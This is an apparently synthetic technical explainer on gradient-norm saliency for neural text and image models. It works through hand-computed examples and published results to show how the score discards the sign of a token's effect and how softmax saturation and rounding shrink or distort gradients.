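# Limits of gradient-norm saliency: missing sign and saturated outputs

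## What a gradient-norm score measures

Gradient-norm saliency estimates which parts of an input matter most to a neural network's output. In a text model, each word's score is the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the numbers that represent that word. One forward and one backward pass produce the scores for all words, so the method takes little compute even on long inputs. Researchers have used it to locate objects in photographs, explain sentiment classifiers and study how rewording affects language models.

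The method has two known limits. A norm is never negative, so the score does not distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it. The gradient also measures only how the output responds to small changes around the given input, so a word that mattered a great deal can score close to zero if the output no longer responds to small changes in it.

### From a sentence to a score

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels text as positive or negative. Given the sentence "I hate the movie", it first splits the text into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned during training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, ran this sentence through three small networks that used 60 numbers per word, whereas large language models use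 thousands.

The network's layers combine the embeddings and output one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose the logits are 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of "negative" is then e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. A language model does the same over its vocabulary, with one logit for every possible next token.

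Because an embedding consists of ordinary numbers, one can nudge any of them and see how the output moves. Call the output f (for now, the logit for "negative") and the embedding of token number i eᵢ. The derivative of f with respect to one of the numbers in eᵢ is the rate at which f changes as that number rises. The list of these derivatives, one for each number in the embedding, is the gradient of f with respect to the token, written ∂f/∂eᵢ. The gradient-norm score is its length:

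sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

The two common measures of a gradient's length are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. If embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient for "hate" were (3, −4), the L2 score would be 5 and the L1 score 7. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the L1 norm and divides each word's score by the sentence total, so that the scores add up to one. Gradient norms can also score parts of a network other than its input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for large language models, lists the gradient norm among the common ways of finding influential internal components.

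### Origins, and the choice of output

An early paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), explains a prediction by the gradient of the class probability with respect to the input features, and keeps the sign of each entry. In the two-class version, a positive entry means that raising the feature would raise the probability of the positive class. The paper applies the method to iris flowers, handwritten digits and the toxicity of chemical compounds. It also gives an example of the second limit. In a toy data set with three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours, the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there. Second derivatives recover which axis matters at such a peak, but not which direction along it. Baehrens and colleagues concede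 that even second derivatives give no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat over a whole region.

When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they discarded the sign by taking the absolute value of the derivative for each pixel. For colour images, they took the largest absolute value across the channels. They interpreted the result as a map of the pixels that need the least change to move the class score the most. The maps carried information about where objects were. In a 2013 localisation contest, they gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions.

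Li and colleagues extended the method to text and plotted the absolute derivative for each embedding dimension separately. Combining those values into one norm per token was a small further step. Nobody can interpret an increase in the 17th number in the embedding of "hate" the way a botanist can interpret an increase in petal length, so discarding the sign of its derivative seems to lose little.

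These papers also differ in which output they differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability, and Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. Li and colleagues define their score on the class score but plot derivatives of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For the correct class, the probability and the usual classification loss rank the tokens in an input the same way. That loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its gradient has the same length as the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so switching between them multiplies every token's score in an input by the same factor.

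Replacing the logit with the probability is a bigger change. A probability can rise because its own logit rose or because the others fell, so Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images typical of a class. With more than two classes, this difference can change how the tokens rank. The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1, an effect known as softmax saturation.

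### The norm as an upper bound

Suppose that a small vector d is added to the embedding e of one token, and write g for the gradient. To first order, which means treating the model as linear around the actual input,

f(e + d) ≈ f(e) + g · d

where g · d is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add them up. The dot product also equals ‖g‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

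|g · d| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its two sides are equal only when d points along the gradient or directly against it. The L2 score is therefore the largest first-order change in the output that a step of length one can cause. Baehrens and colleagues derive their explanation from a step in the same direction, the unit step that changes the probability most.

For the gradient (3, −4), the change in f depends on the direction of the step. A step of (0.6, −0.8) has length one and changes f by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which equals the L2 score. A step of (0.8, 0.6) is just as long but changes f by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. (On a real network both steps would have to be smaller, since the linear approximation holds only nearby.) The L1 score is also a largest first-order change, but for steps that can move each number in the embedding independently by up to one unit. Here the step (1,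 −1) gives the largest change, 3 + 4 = 7.

Text edits can rarely follow the gradient, the direction in which the output increases fastest. For example, a step along the gradient from "hate" normally ends at a point that is not the embedding of any word. A person can replace the word or delete it, but each of these edits changes the input in its own direction, which may differ greatly from the gradient.

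Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), the embedding of "hate" is (4, 3), and deleting the word means setting its embedding to zero, so that d = (−4, −3). The score and the length of the step are both 5, so the first-order change could be as large as 25. It is actually −12 + 12 = 0. If the model were exactly linear, deleting this token would not change the output, but its score would still be 5. The norm depends only on the gradient's length, not on its direction relative to the embedding. Gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, accounts for that direction and keeps the sign.

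### Sensitivity, removal and direction

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, notes that the literature uses "attribution", "importance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" as synonyms. This is harmful because it conflates at least three questions about a token: how strongly the output responds to a small change in it, how different the output would be without it, and whether it pushed the output up or down.

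The gradient norm is a good measure of how strongly a model responds to small changes in its input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the gradient is always reliable for questions about the model's behaviour under sufficiently small perturbations. It also shows that two popular alternatives can fail on these questions. These are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path. The plain gradient is therefore a sound choice for finding where a classifier is fragile to slight changes.

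A token's gradient norm differs from the effect of the token's presence. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates local attribution, the response to infinitesimal changes, from global attribution, the effect of a feature relative to a reference value. Even in a linear model, the two can rank features in opposite orders, because the gradient contains only the weights. A feature with a small weight and a large value can add more to the output than one with a large weight and a tiny value. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same pattern in a small regression, where plain gradients gave the features with linear effects a relevance close to one throughout and so did not show how much each had added to a particular prediction.

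The direct way to measure presence is ablation, which means removing or replacing a token and recording how the output changes. Ablation needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a vector of zeros, a mask token or the token that a model uses for unknown words. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls turning features off the more natural question to ask, but lists the difficulty of setting reference values and the heavy computation as drawbacks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the altered inputs are also unnatural. For example, the sentence "I the movie" is unlikely to have appeared in the classifier's training data.

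The result of an ablation can also depend on the baseline that replaces the word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with the unknown-word token and fits a linear model to the results. For a classifier with one attention layer, it shows that a word's LIME score falls to nearly zero whenever the unknown-word token would feed about the same signal into the network as the word itself. Even so, ablation at least addresses how a word's presence affects the output.

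Li and colleagues found a case where a network's sensitivity to a clause did not match the effect of removing it. They gave their networks the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, the saliency fell on the second clause and not the first. But the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone confidently positive, so removing the low-scoring clause reversed the label. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation and may not suffice for highly nonlinear models. One sentence and one small network are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to refute the idea that a low score means a word did not matter.

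A gradient norm has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word pushes the model's output up or down. Lopardo and colleagues compared several methods on a review containing the word "questionable". All of them, including the L1 and L2 norms, ranked the word as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input marked its contribution as negative.

The field's vocabulary obscures these differences. Huang and colleagues introduce the gradient's magnitude as a measure of the decision's sensitivity to changes in the input. A few lines later they normalise it and call the result the proportion of a word's contribution, although dividing by a total still gives a measure of sensitivity.

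### Where an upper bound is what one wants

Some problems are about the worst case. Large language models often give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing, and in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) used the inequality above to study why. They compare two such prompts through their hidden states, the vectors the model computes at a given layer. To first order, the difference in the log-probability of the next token is at most the norm of the gradient at one hidden state times the distance between the two states. The gradient is taken at a layer's hidden state instead of a single input token, but the mathematics is the same. The sign hardly matters here, since a shift either way counts as instability, and nobody knows in advance which rewording a user will choose.

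Liu and Chu tested eleven open models with up to about four billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates and 500 examples from each of several data sets. In the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the gradient norm fell from the early layers to the late ones, while the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing to about 70, and the product of the two rose. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to score higher on an existing measure of how much correctness varies between templates.

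That correlation provides evidence that the inequality cannot, because a high bound permits a large change without requiring one. The linear approximation may also be unreliable over a distance of 70, and Liu and Chu list the approximation among their limitations. Their most direct evidence is an intervention on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which they overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's. The average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This supports the role of the distance between hidden states but does not test the gradient norm. They nevertheless call the norm the hidden state's "overall contribution" to the log-probability, which is a stronger claim than their derivation supports.

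## A sentiment example in which opposite words get equal scores

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much information a gradient norm discards. The model represents each token by an embedding of two numbers, adds the embeddings up, and takes the dot product of the sum with the weights w = (3, −4):

f = w · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The output f is the logit for "positive". The input contains each of the vocabulary's three words once. Their embeddings add up to (1, 1), so f = 3 − 4 = −1 and the model leans negative.

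Raising any number in a token's embedding by a small amount changes f by that amount times the matching weight. So the gradient is w for every token, and every L2 score is 5.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1, 0) | (3, −4) | 5 | +3 |
| terrible | (0, 1) | (3, −4) | 5 | −4 |
| the | (0, 0) | (3, −4) | 5 | 0 |

The gradient norm loses the size of each word's contribution as well as its sign. If it lost only the sign, the scores would be 3, 4 and 0, and a reader could at least see that "the" adds nothing. The score of 5 is still a correct measure of sensitivity.

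Tokens can also get equal scores in a large model. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained small classifiers on the average of the token vectors inside BERT, a widely used language model. A classifier whose only input is the average responds in the same way to a small change in any token's vector, so all tokens in a sentence have the same gradient and equal gradient norms, however complicated the classifier is. Mohebbi and colleagues instead used the dot product of the shared gradient with each token's vector. For a classifier that classified a sentence's object as singular or plural, this picked out articles and the ending "-s". For a classifier that estimated sentence length, they dropped the sign of the products and still found that full stops and other closing tokens contributed most in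 the higher layers.

In most networks, the gradients do differ between tokens. Lopardo and colleagues derive them for a classifier with one attention layer, which combines the tokens' signals in a weighted average. With a single set of attention weights, their formula has the form

gᵢ = αᵢ (a + cᵢ b)

where αᵢ is the attention weight of token i, and a and b are vectors that all tokens in the input share. The number cᵢ is positive if the token's signal pushes the output up more than the average signal does, and negative if it pushes it up less. Two words that lie equally far above and below the average, and receive equal attention, have gradients a + cb and a − cb times the same weight. If a and b are at right angles, the two norms are identical. Otherwise one norm is larger, but which one depends on the angle between a and b, so a reader cannot infer the sign from the size.

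*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, software that displays token scores, gives an example from a trained sentiment classifier. The classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changes the label to positive with very high confidence. The signed scores change substantially, but the gradient norms barely change.

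### The sign depends on the comparison

A gradient such as g = (3, −4) has no sign until someone specifies a change d to the embedding. The dot product g · d is then a single number, which can be positive, negative or zero. It is +3 for d = (1, 0) and −4 for d = (0, 1).

Whether "terrible" supports or opposes the positive label therefore depends on what replaces it. Deleting the word, which here means setting its embedding to zero, is the change (0, −1) and raises f by 4, from −1 to 3. Replacing it with "great" is the change (1, −1) and raises f by 7, to 6. If the vocabulary also contains "dreadful", with the embedding (0, 2), replacing "terrible" with that word lowers f by 4, to −5. All three figures are exact because the model is linear. "Terrible" therefore counts against the film when compared with a zero embedding, but in its favour when compared with "dreadful".

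With images, the natural change is easier to identify. *A matter of attitude* (2023) notes that a positive derivative means increasing the pixel's value would raise the class score, while a negative derivative means decreasing it would. The paper draws a separate map for each sign, preserving distinctions that absolute values erase, such as a bright object against a dark background. This does not work for text, because the individual numbers in a token embedding have no agreed meaning.

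Averaging the entries of the gradient gives each token one signed number, but it still assumes a particular change to the embedding. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the mean, along with the L1 and L2 norms, among the ways researchers have turned token gradients into scores. In the small model, the mean of (3, −4) is −0.5 for every token, so even "great" gets a negative score. This mean is the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount (here half a unit), and there is no reason why that change should correspond to more or less of a word.

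The sign of the mean also depends on an arbitrary convention. Suppose we flip the sign of the second number in every embedding and of the second weight. The weights become (3, 4), "terrible" becomes (0, −1), and the model gives the same outputs as before. But the mean is now +3.5, while the L2 norm is still 5 and the contributions are still +3, −4 and 0.

Comparing two outputs does not restore the sign either. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a language model predicted one token instead of another, the foil, by taking the gradient of the difference between their outputs and using its L1 norm as the score for each input token. The paper interprets this score as the token's influence in making the prediction more likely and the foil less likely. However, swapping the prediction and the foil reverses the gradient without changing its norm. A word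 therefore gets the same score for "has" over "have" as for "have" over "has", so the score measures how sensitive the choice is to the word but not which option the word favours.

### Gradient times input

Deletion is a common choice of comparison, and gradient times input estimates its effect. Setting the embedding eᵢ to zero is the change d = −eᵢ. To first order, the output after deletion is

f(without token i) ≈ f − gᵢ · eᵢ

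so the output falls by gᵢ · eᵢ. A positive score means that removing the token would lower the output, which is also how the Learning Interpretability Tool defines a positive influence. In the small model the estimate is exact. The scores are +3, −4 and 0, and they add up to f. On any model, the method needs only the backward pass that the norm already requires, plus one dot product per token.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) motivates the gradient norm with the same linear approximation, in which the output is roughly the product of the whole input and its gradient. That product is the sum of the tokens' gradient-times-input scores, so the approximation supports gradient times input more directly than it supports the norm.

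For the classifier with one attention layer, Lopardo and colleagues show that gradient times input and LIME have the same leading term, the token's attention weight times the signal it sends to the output. LIME then subtracts the corresponding term for the unknown-word token, which it uses as the replacement, whereas gradient times input subtracts nothing because its replacement is the zero vector.

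The zero vector need not be the embedding of any word, and nothing in training makes it represent absence. A token whose embedding is zero gets a score of zero however large its gradient is. In the small model, a score of zero is correct for "the", but only because the model was built with the embedding of "the" at the origin.

Moving the origin changes the scores. Suppose we add (0, −2) to every embedding and subtract 24 from the output to compensate. The new embeddings are (1, −2) for "great", (0, −1) for "terrible" and (0, −2) for "the". The model's output and gradient are unchanged for any three-token input, but gradient times input now gives +11, +4 and +8, so "terrible" gets a positive score. This is because the method compares each word with the zero vector, which used to represent a blank and now represents "dreadful", whose embedding was (0, 2). The effect of replacing "terrible"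 with "great" is still 11 − 4 = 7, because a comparison between two actual words does not depend on the origin.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this on a handwritten-digit classifier in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a network on pixels from 0 to 1, then built a second network for pixels from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the first layer's biases. Both networks made the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and had identical gradient maps, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. When the researchers instead shifted the inputs by an image of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the explanation of a digit.

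One could defend a method that compares inputs with zero by arguing that a real model has only one origin, and that the method's result should change when zero means something else. This defence is reasonable for images in which zero means black, but weaker for embeddings, because nobody knows what the zero vector represents in the model.

Cancellation is another drawback of the signed score. The embedding (4, 3) scored zero earlier against the gradient (3, −4) because two large effects offset each other. In a nonlinear model the gradient varies from point to point, and a small change can determine the score's sign. If the first entry of the gradient were 3.1, the score would be +0.4, and if it were 2.9, the score would be −0.4. The gradient's norm would barely change, from 5 to 5.06 or 4.94.

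### What a real gradient points to

An informal experiment with ModernBERT-large, a 2024 language model that fills in blanks, shows what information the full gradient vector contains beyond its length. The prompt is "The animal that says bark is a" followed by a blank. The target is the probabilities the model gives for the blank when "neigh" replaces "bark". The gradient measures how the mismatch between this target and the model's prediction for the original prompt changes with the input.

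"Says" and "animal" were among the three tokens with the largest L2 norms. The norms show where a small change to an embedding would affect the mismatch most, but they don't show that the useful change is from "bark" to "neigh".

The direction of the gradient does contain a faint hint of this kind. A search for the vocabulary embeddings that best matched the raw gradients gave mixed results. An optimiser then adjusted the embeddings to reduce the mismatch. After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved by 0.8, compared with a distance of about 2.5 between "bark" and "neigh". It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, with a cosine of about 0.3 between its movement and the direction to "neigh".

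Even so, after 10,000 steps the nearest word to the moved embedding was still "bark". In a wider set of 64 examples, "bark" was an outlier. The optimiser could also reach the target from random starting embeddings that didn't correspond to any sentence. Following the gradient leads to whatever nearby vectors produce the desired output, and these may not resemble words.

The experiment also shows a weakness of gradient times input. The gradients were almost perpendicular to the original embeddings, with cosines of about −0.01, so their dot products were only about 1% of the largest value that their lengths would allow. This extreme case of the cancellation problem is probably due to the model's design. ModernBERT normalises each embedding before its first layer, which removes the embedding's overall scale. Halving an embedding therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, and the output's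 slope towards the zero embedding is almost flat. To first order, deleting any word then appears to have hardly any effect, whatever the word contributes.

### Does the sign help?

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) compared signed scores with their absolute values on 16 classification data sets. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase, medical diagnosis and question answering. The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, in versions with 125 million and 355 million parameters.

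Their test masks the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's performance falls. Masked text is unnatural, which could itself cause a fall. To prevent this, Madsen and colleagues masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of the examples during fine-tuning. This did not reduce performance on ordinary text. A statistical check found masked inputs consistent with those the model was trained on, except in a few data sets when all tokens were masked.

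The test then masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until no tokens remain. A signed method first masks the tokens with the most positive scores, while an absolute method first masks those with the largest absolute scores. The result is the average difference in performance between this procedure and random masking, across all masking levels.

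The table shows the gaps in percentage points for the smaller model on SST-2 (film-review sentences) and bAbI-2 (synthetic reading questions). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path that starts at the zero vector. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in output.

| Method | SST-2, absolute | SST-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | Data sets where the sign helped |
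|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 12.2 | – | 28.5 | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | −3.7 | 27.3 | 19.7 | 0 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 15 of 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 16.6 | 51.6 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 16 of 16 |

Keeping the sign roughly tripled the gap for leave-one-out on SST-2. But it made gradient times input worse on every data set, and worse than masking at random on seven of them. The plain norm beat the signed version of gradient times input on all 16 data sets and the absolute version on 15. The sign also hurt gradient times input in the larger model on SST-2, where it scored 5.4 without the sign and −3.4 with it.

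The norm in this experiment differs slightly from the one defined earlier because Madsen and colleagues differentiate with respect to a list with one entry for each vocabulary word. Each entry of their gradient is the first-order effect of adding some of the corresponding word's embedding at the token's position. Their gradient times input is still the usual dot product, so the difference does not affect the comparison between the signed and absolute versions of gradient times input.

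The test favours signed methods because they can mask the words that support the correct label first and so push the model towards the opposite label, which absolute methods do not aim to do. Madsen and colleagues leave the reader to decide whether the comparison is fair. Leave-one-out has a further advantage because it computes its scores with the same mask token as the test. Neither advantage explains the poor result of gradient times input, which is signed but still scored worse than its own absolute value.

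Madsen and colleagues call the poor performance of input times gradient curious, because integrated gradients also multiplies gradients by the input. Both methods also use the zero baseline, so the baseline alone cannot be the cause. The remaining difference is that input times gradient relies on a single gradient at the actual input. RoBERTa's design offers a possible reason why this matters, which the paper does not test. The model adds a position embedding to each word embedding and then normalises the sum. As in ModernBERT, this makes the gradient nearly perpendicular to the vector being normalised. The word's score must therefore be almost exactly the negative of the added vector's score, and the added vector is the same for every word at that position. This makes the score's sign poor evidence about the word. The absolute value might still be useful because it tends to be larger where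 the gradient is longer, and the norm measures that length directly.

Users mostly see the sign of a score as a colour. The Learning Interpretability Tool shows gradient norms in purple on a scale from 0 to 1, where darker means more salient, and signed scores on a scale from −1 to 1, with red or pink for negative and green for positive. In its tutorial, gradient times input colours one film-review sentence entirely pink, the opposite of the other methods' results. The tutorial advises against relying much on gradient times input for the classifier used there.

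## Confident predictions that shrink every token's gradient

The second limit of gradient norms is that they can be near zero for tokens that mattered. This happens only where the output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input hardly change it. The softmax, the last step of the network, can saturate because a probability cannot exceed one. When the predicted class has a probability of 0.9999, every token's gradient is therefore tiny, including those of the tokens that decided the prediction.

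### The factor that all tokens share

Write zₖ for the logit of class k, pₖ for its probability and t for the target, the class whose prediction one wants to explain. By the definition of the softmax,

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over all classes. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to one input token's embedding. Differentiating both sides gives

∇ log pₜ = ∇zₜ − Σ pₖ ∇zₖ

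so the gradient is that of the target's logit minus an average over all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the same formula for the training loss, with the sign reversed.

The average includes the target itself, with weight pₜ. Separating that term from the others and taking out a factor of 1 − pₜ gives

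∇ log pₜ = (1 − pₜ) b

b = ∇zₜ − Σ wₖ ∇zₖ, with wₖ = pₖ / (1 − pₜ)

where the sum now runs only over the target's rivals. The weights wₖ are the rivals' shares of the remaining probability. If the target has a probability of 0.96 and two rivals have 0.03 and 0.01, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The vector b therefore measures how a change to the token moves the target's logit relative to its rivals.

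The gradient of the probability itself has one more factor, and the gradient of the log-odds, log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)), has none:

∇pₜ = pₜ (1 − pₜ) b

∇ log-odds = b

The factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is largest at pₜ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero as pₜ approaches 0 or 1, while 1 − pₜ falls towards zero only as pₜ approaches 1. Someone explaining why a model gave a class a probability of only 0.01 will therefore find small gradients for the probability but almost full-sized ones for the log-probability.

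### The same ranking on a different scale

Suppose b has length 4 for one token and 1 for another, and the target's probability is 0.5. Adding a constant of about 4.6 to the target's logit raises the probability to 0.99, and adding it again raises the probability to 0.9999. The constant has no gradient and does not change the rivals' shares of the remaining probability, so b stays the same for both tokens. Their gradient norms are as follows.

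| Probability of the target | Norms for the probability | Norms for the log-probability | Norms for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 | 2 and 0.5 | 4 and 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 4 and 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0004 and 0.0001 | 0.0004 and 0.0001 | 4 and 1 |

The probability gradients fall by a factor of 2,500, but the first token's score is four times the second's throughout. Softmax saturation therefore leaves the ranking within one input intact. It also makes no difference to a method that divides each token's score by the input's total, as Huang and colleagues do. In a two-class model with a single logit, that logit is the log-odds, so it must rank the tokens exactly as the probability does. (The experiments with planted shortcuts, described later, also found that logits and probabilities gave the same results for gradient norms.)

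Conclusions that depend on the size of the scores are less reliable. Suppose a tool highlights every token whose probability gradient has a norm above 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it highlights both tokens. At 0.99, it highlights only the first, because the second scores 0.0099, and at 0.9999 it highlights neither. A user could take the last result to mean that no word mattered, when the only difference is a constant unrelated to either word.

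Confident predictions also distort comparisons between inputs. A token whose b has length 4 scores 0.0004 in a text that the model classifies with a probability of 0.9999. A token whose b has length 1 scores 0.25 in a text classified with a probability of 0.5, more than 600 times as much. An average over a data set therefore mostly reflects the uncertain cases. Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts, its b always has length 4, and the model's prediction has a probability of 0.9999 in 99 of them and 0.5 in the last. The last text then contributes 96% of the word's total score.

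These scores still measure sensitivity correctly, but they are poor estimates of the effect of deleting a token. For example, if a model's log-odds are the sum of its tokens' contributions and total 9.2, the predicted probability is 0.9999. Deleting a token that contributes 12 lowers the log-odds to −2.8 and the probability to about 0.06, but the first-order estimate of the fall in probability is only 0.0012.

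A token that contributes −12 gets a first-order estimate of the same size with the opposite sign. Deleting that token can raise the probability by no more than 0.0001, because the probability is already 0.9999. So although saturation preserves the ranking of the gradients, that ranking reflects the tokens' effects on the log-odds, which can be very different from their effects on the probability.

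### Rounding and noise

The shared factor preserves the ranking only if the computer calculates it accurately. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p rounds to zero once p exceeds about 0.9999999. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when they used rewards to train language models on competition mathematics and on operating apps through code. It affected roughly 30–40% of the tokens the models produced, many of them chat formatting or programming syntax, which a model can predict with almost complete certainty.

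When a prediction is very confident, rounding can make the gradient point in the wrong direction. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to each logit, which is 1 − pₜ for the target and −pₖ for each rival. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near one, so a rival's probability of 10⁻⁹ survives while the target's 1 − pₜ rounds to zero. The resulting gradient includes the rivals' terms but not the target's.

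The two tokens from the table show how this can reverse a ranking. Let the target's probability be 1 − 10⁻⁸, and let the logits have these gradients:

| Token | Gradient of the target's logit | Average gradient of the rivals | b | Correct norm | Norm after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Second | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

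The first token affects only the target's logit, so rounding reduces its score to zero. The second token's score doubles because the target's term no longer offsets the rivals' terms.

Petrenko and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's parameters during training, not saliency scores. It is a fairly safe inference that saliency has the same error, since its backward pass begins with the same softmax step. The 30–40% figure may not carry over, because it comes from text the models generated themselves, and a model is usually less certain about text from another source.

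The researchers fixed the problem by recalculating the affected terms in 64-bit arithmetic. This made much less difference to training than their other numerical corrections, mainly because training adds up the gradients from many predictions, and the affected ones are tiny beside those of less certain tokens. The errors can matter much more in a saliency map, which compares the tiny gradients of a single prediction with each other. An error as large as those gradients can change the map completely.

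Srinivas and Fleuret argue that random irregularities left over from training can easily dominate the loss gradient of a confident prediction, because that gradient is close to zero. They illustrate how sensitive gradients are by adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.0001 but changes its slope by up to 0.1, which is more than either token's log-probability gradient at a probability of 0.99.

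Noise distorts a ranking more as confidence rises only if it arises at or after the softmax, as the ripple and rounding errors do. Irregularities in the network itself reach the output through the logits, so they are part of b, and the factor 1 − pₜ shrinks them along with the rest of b. They can still distort a ranking, but no more at a confidence of 0.9999 than at 0.5.

### Using the target's logit

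The most common way to avoid the factor is to skip the softmax and differentiate the target's logit. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier that combines several kinds of data, such as a heart scan and a table of patient measurements, when some of the data are missing. The system fills in the missing data, scores each piece of the completed input, and then reduces the classifier's attention to low-scoring pieces. The score is a variant of gradient times input that sums the absolute values of the products, so positive and negative products cannot cancel.

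Shi and colleagues justify using the logit by comparing derivatives. When the model is confident, the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to all the logits are close to zero, while the derivative of the target's logit with respect to itself is always one. They conclude that the log-probability may underestimate the contribution of informative pieces. This is true in absolute terms, but the shared factor shrinks the scores of uninformative pieces by the same proportion.

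How much this matters depends on what happens to the scores next. For inputs with more than three pieces, the system subtracts the input's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shared factor except when the scores are almost zero. Two of the six data sets have only two or three pieces per input. There the system compares the raw scores with a threshold that it shares across all inputs, and softmax saturation would do real damage. (Standardising two different scores always gives about −0.71 and 0.71, so it would discard their sizes.)

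The experiments do not measure the benefit of using the logit, because every gradient score in them uses it. Under the most severe missing-data conditions, average performance over the six data sets was 84.3 with random scores, 84.7 with the gradient norm and 85.6 with the system's own score, on a scale that mixes accuracy with another percentage measure. These averages measure the classifier's performance with each score, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the scores identify what mattered.

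A more basic drawback of the raw logit is that its gradient can change without affecting the model's probabilities. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this amount can be a function of the input, g(x). Adding g(x) to every logit gives a model with the same probabilities for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g, which can be anything.

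For example, suppose the rivals' logits have zero gradient, and the target's logit has a gradient of (4, 0) for the first token and (1, 0) for the second. Let g have a gradient of zero for the first token and (9, 0) for the second. Adding g to every logit changes the target logit's gradients to (4, 0) and (10, 0), which reverses the tokens' ranking. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds don't change, because g cancels out of them.

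Even when nobody has added an arbitrary function to a network's logits, the usual training loss does not determine the part that all logits share, because it depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients so often look meaningful in practice. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients are clearer when this model is closer to real images.

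They tested this by training several versions of a 100-class image classifier. One version had an extra training term that brought the implicit model closer to the data, a second had a term that pushed it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To judge the gradient maps, they replaced the pixels with the lowest scores and checked how well the classifier's accuracy held up. The maps from the first and third versions did best, and those from the second did worst. The second version classified images more accurately than the first (74.9% against 72.2%), so poor accuracy doesn't explain its worse maps.

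In another experiment, they used the maps from all the versions to choose which pixels to replace for the standard classifier. The maps from the first and third versions worked better than the standard classifier's own. This suggests that logit gradients contain a good deal that has little to do with their own network's decision, although a cleaner map may also help by outlining the object, whose pixels any classifier needs. The paper advises against using logit gradients for interpretability.

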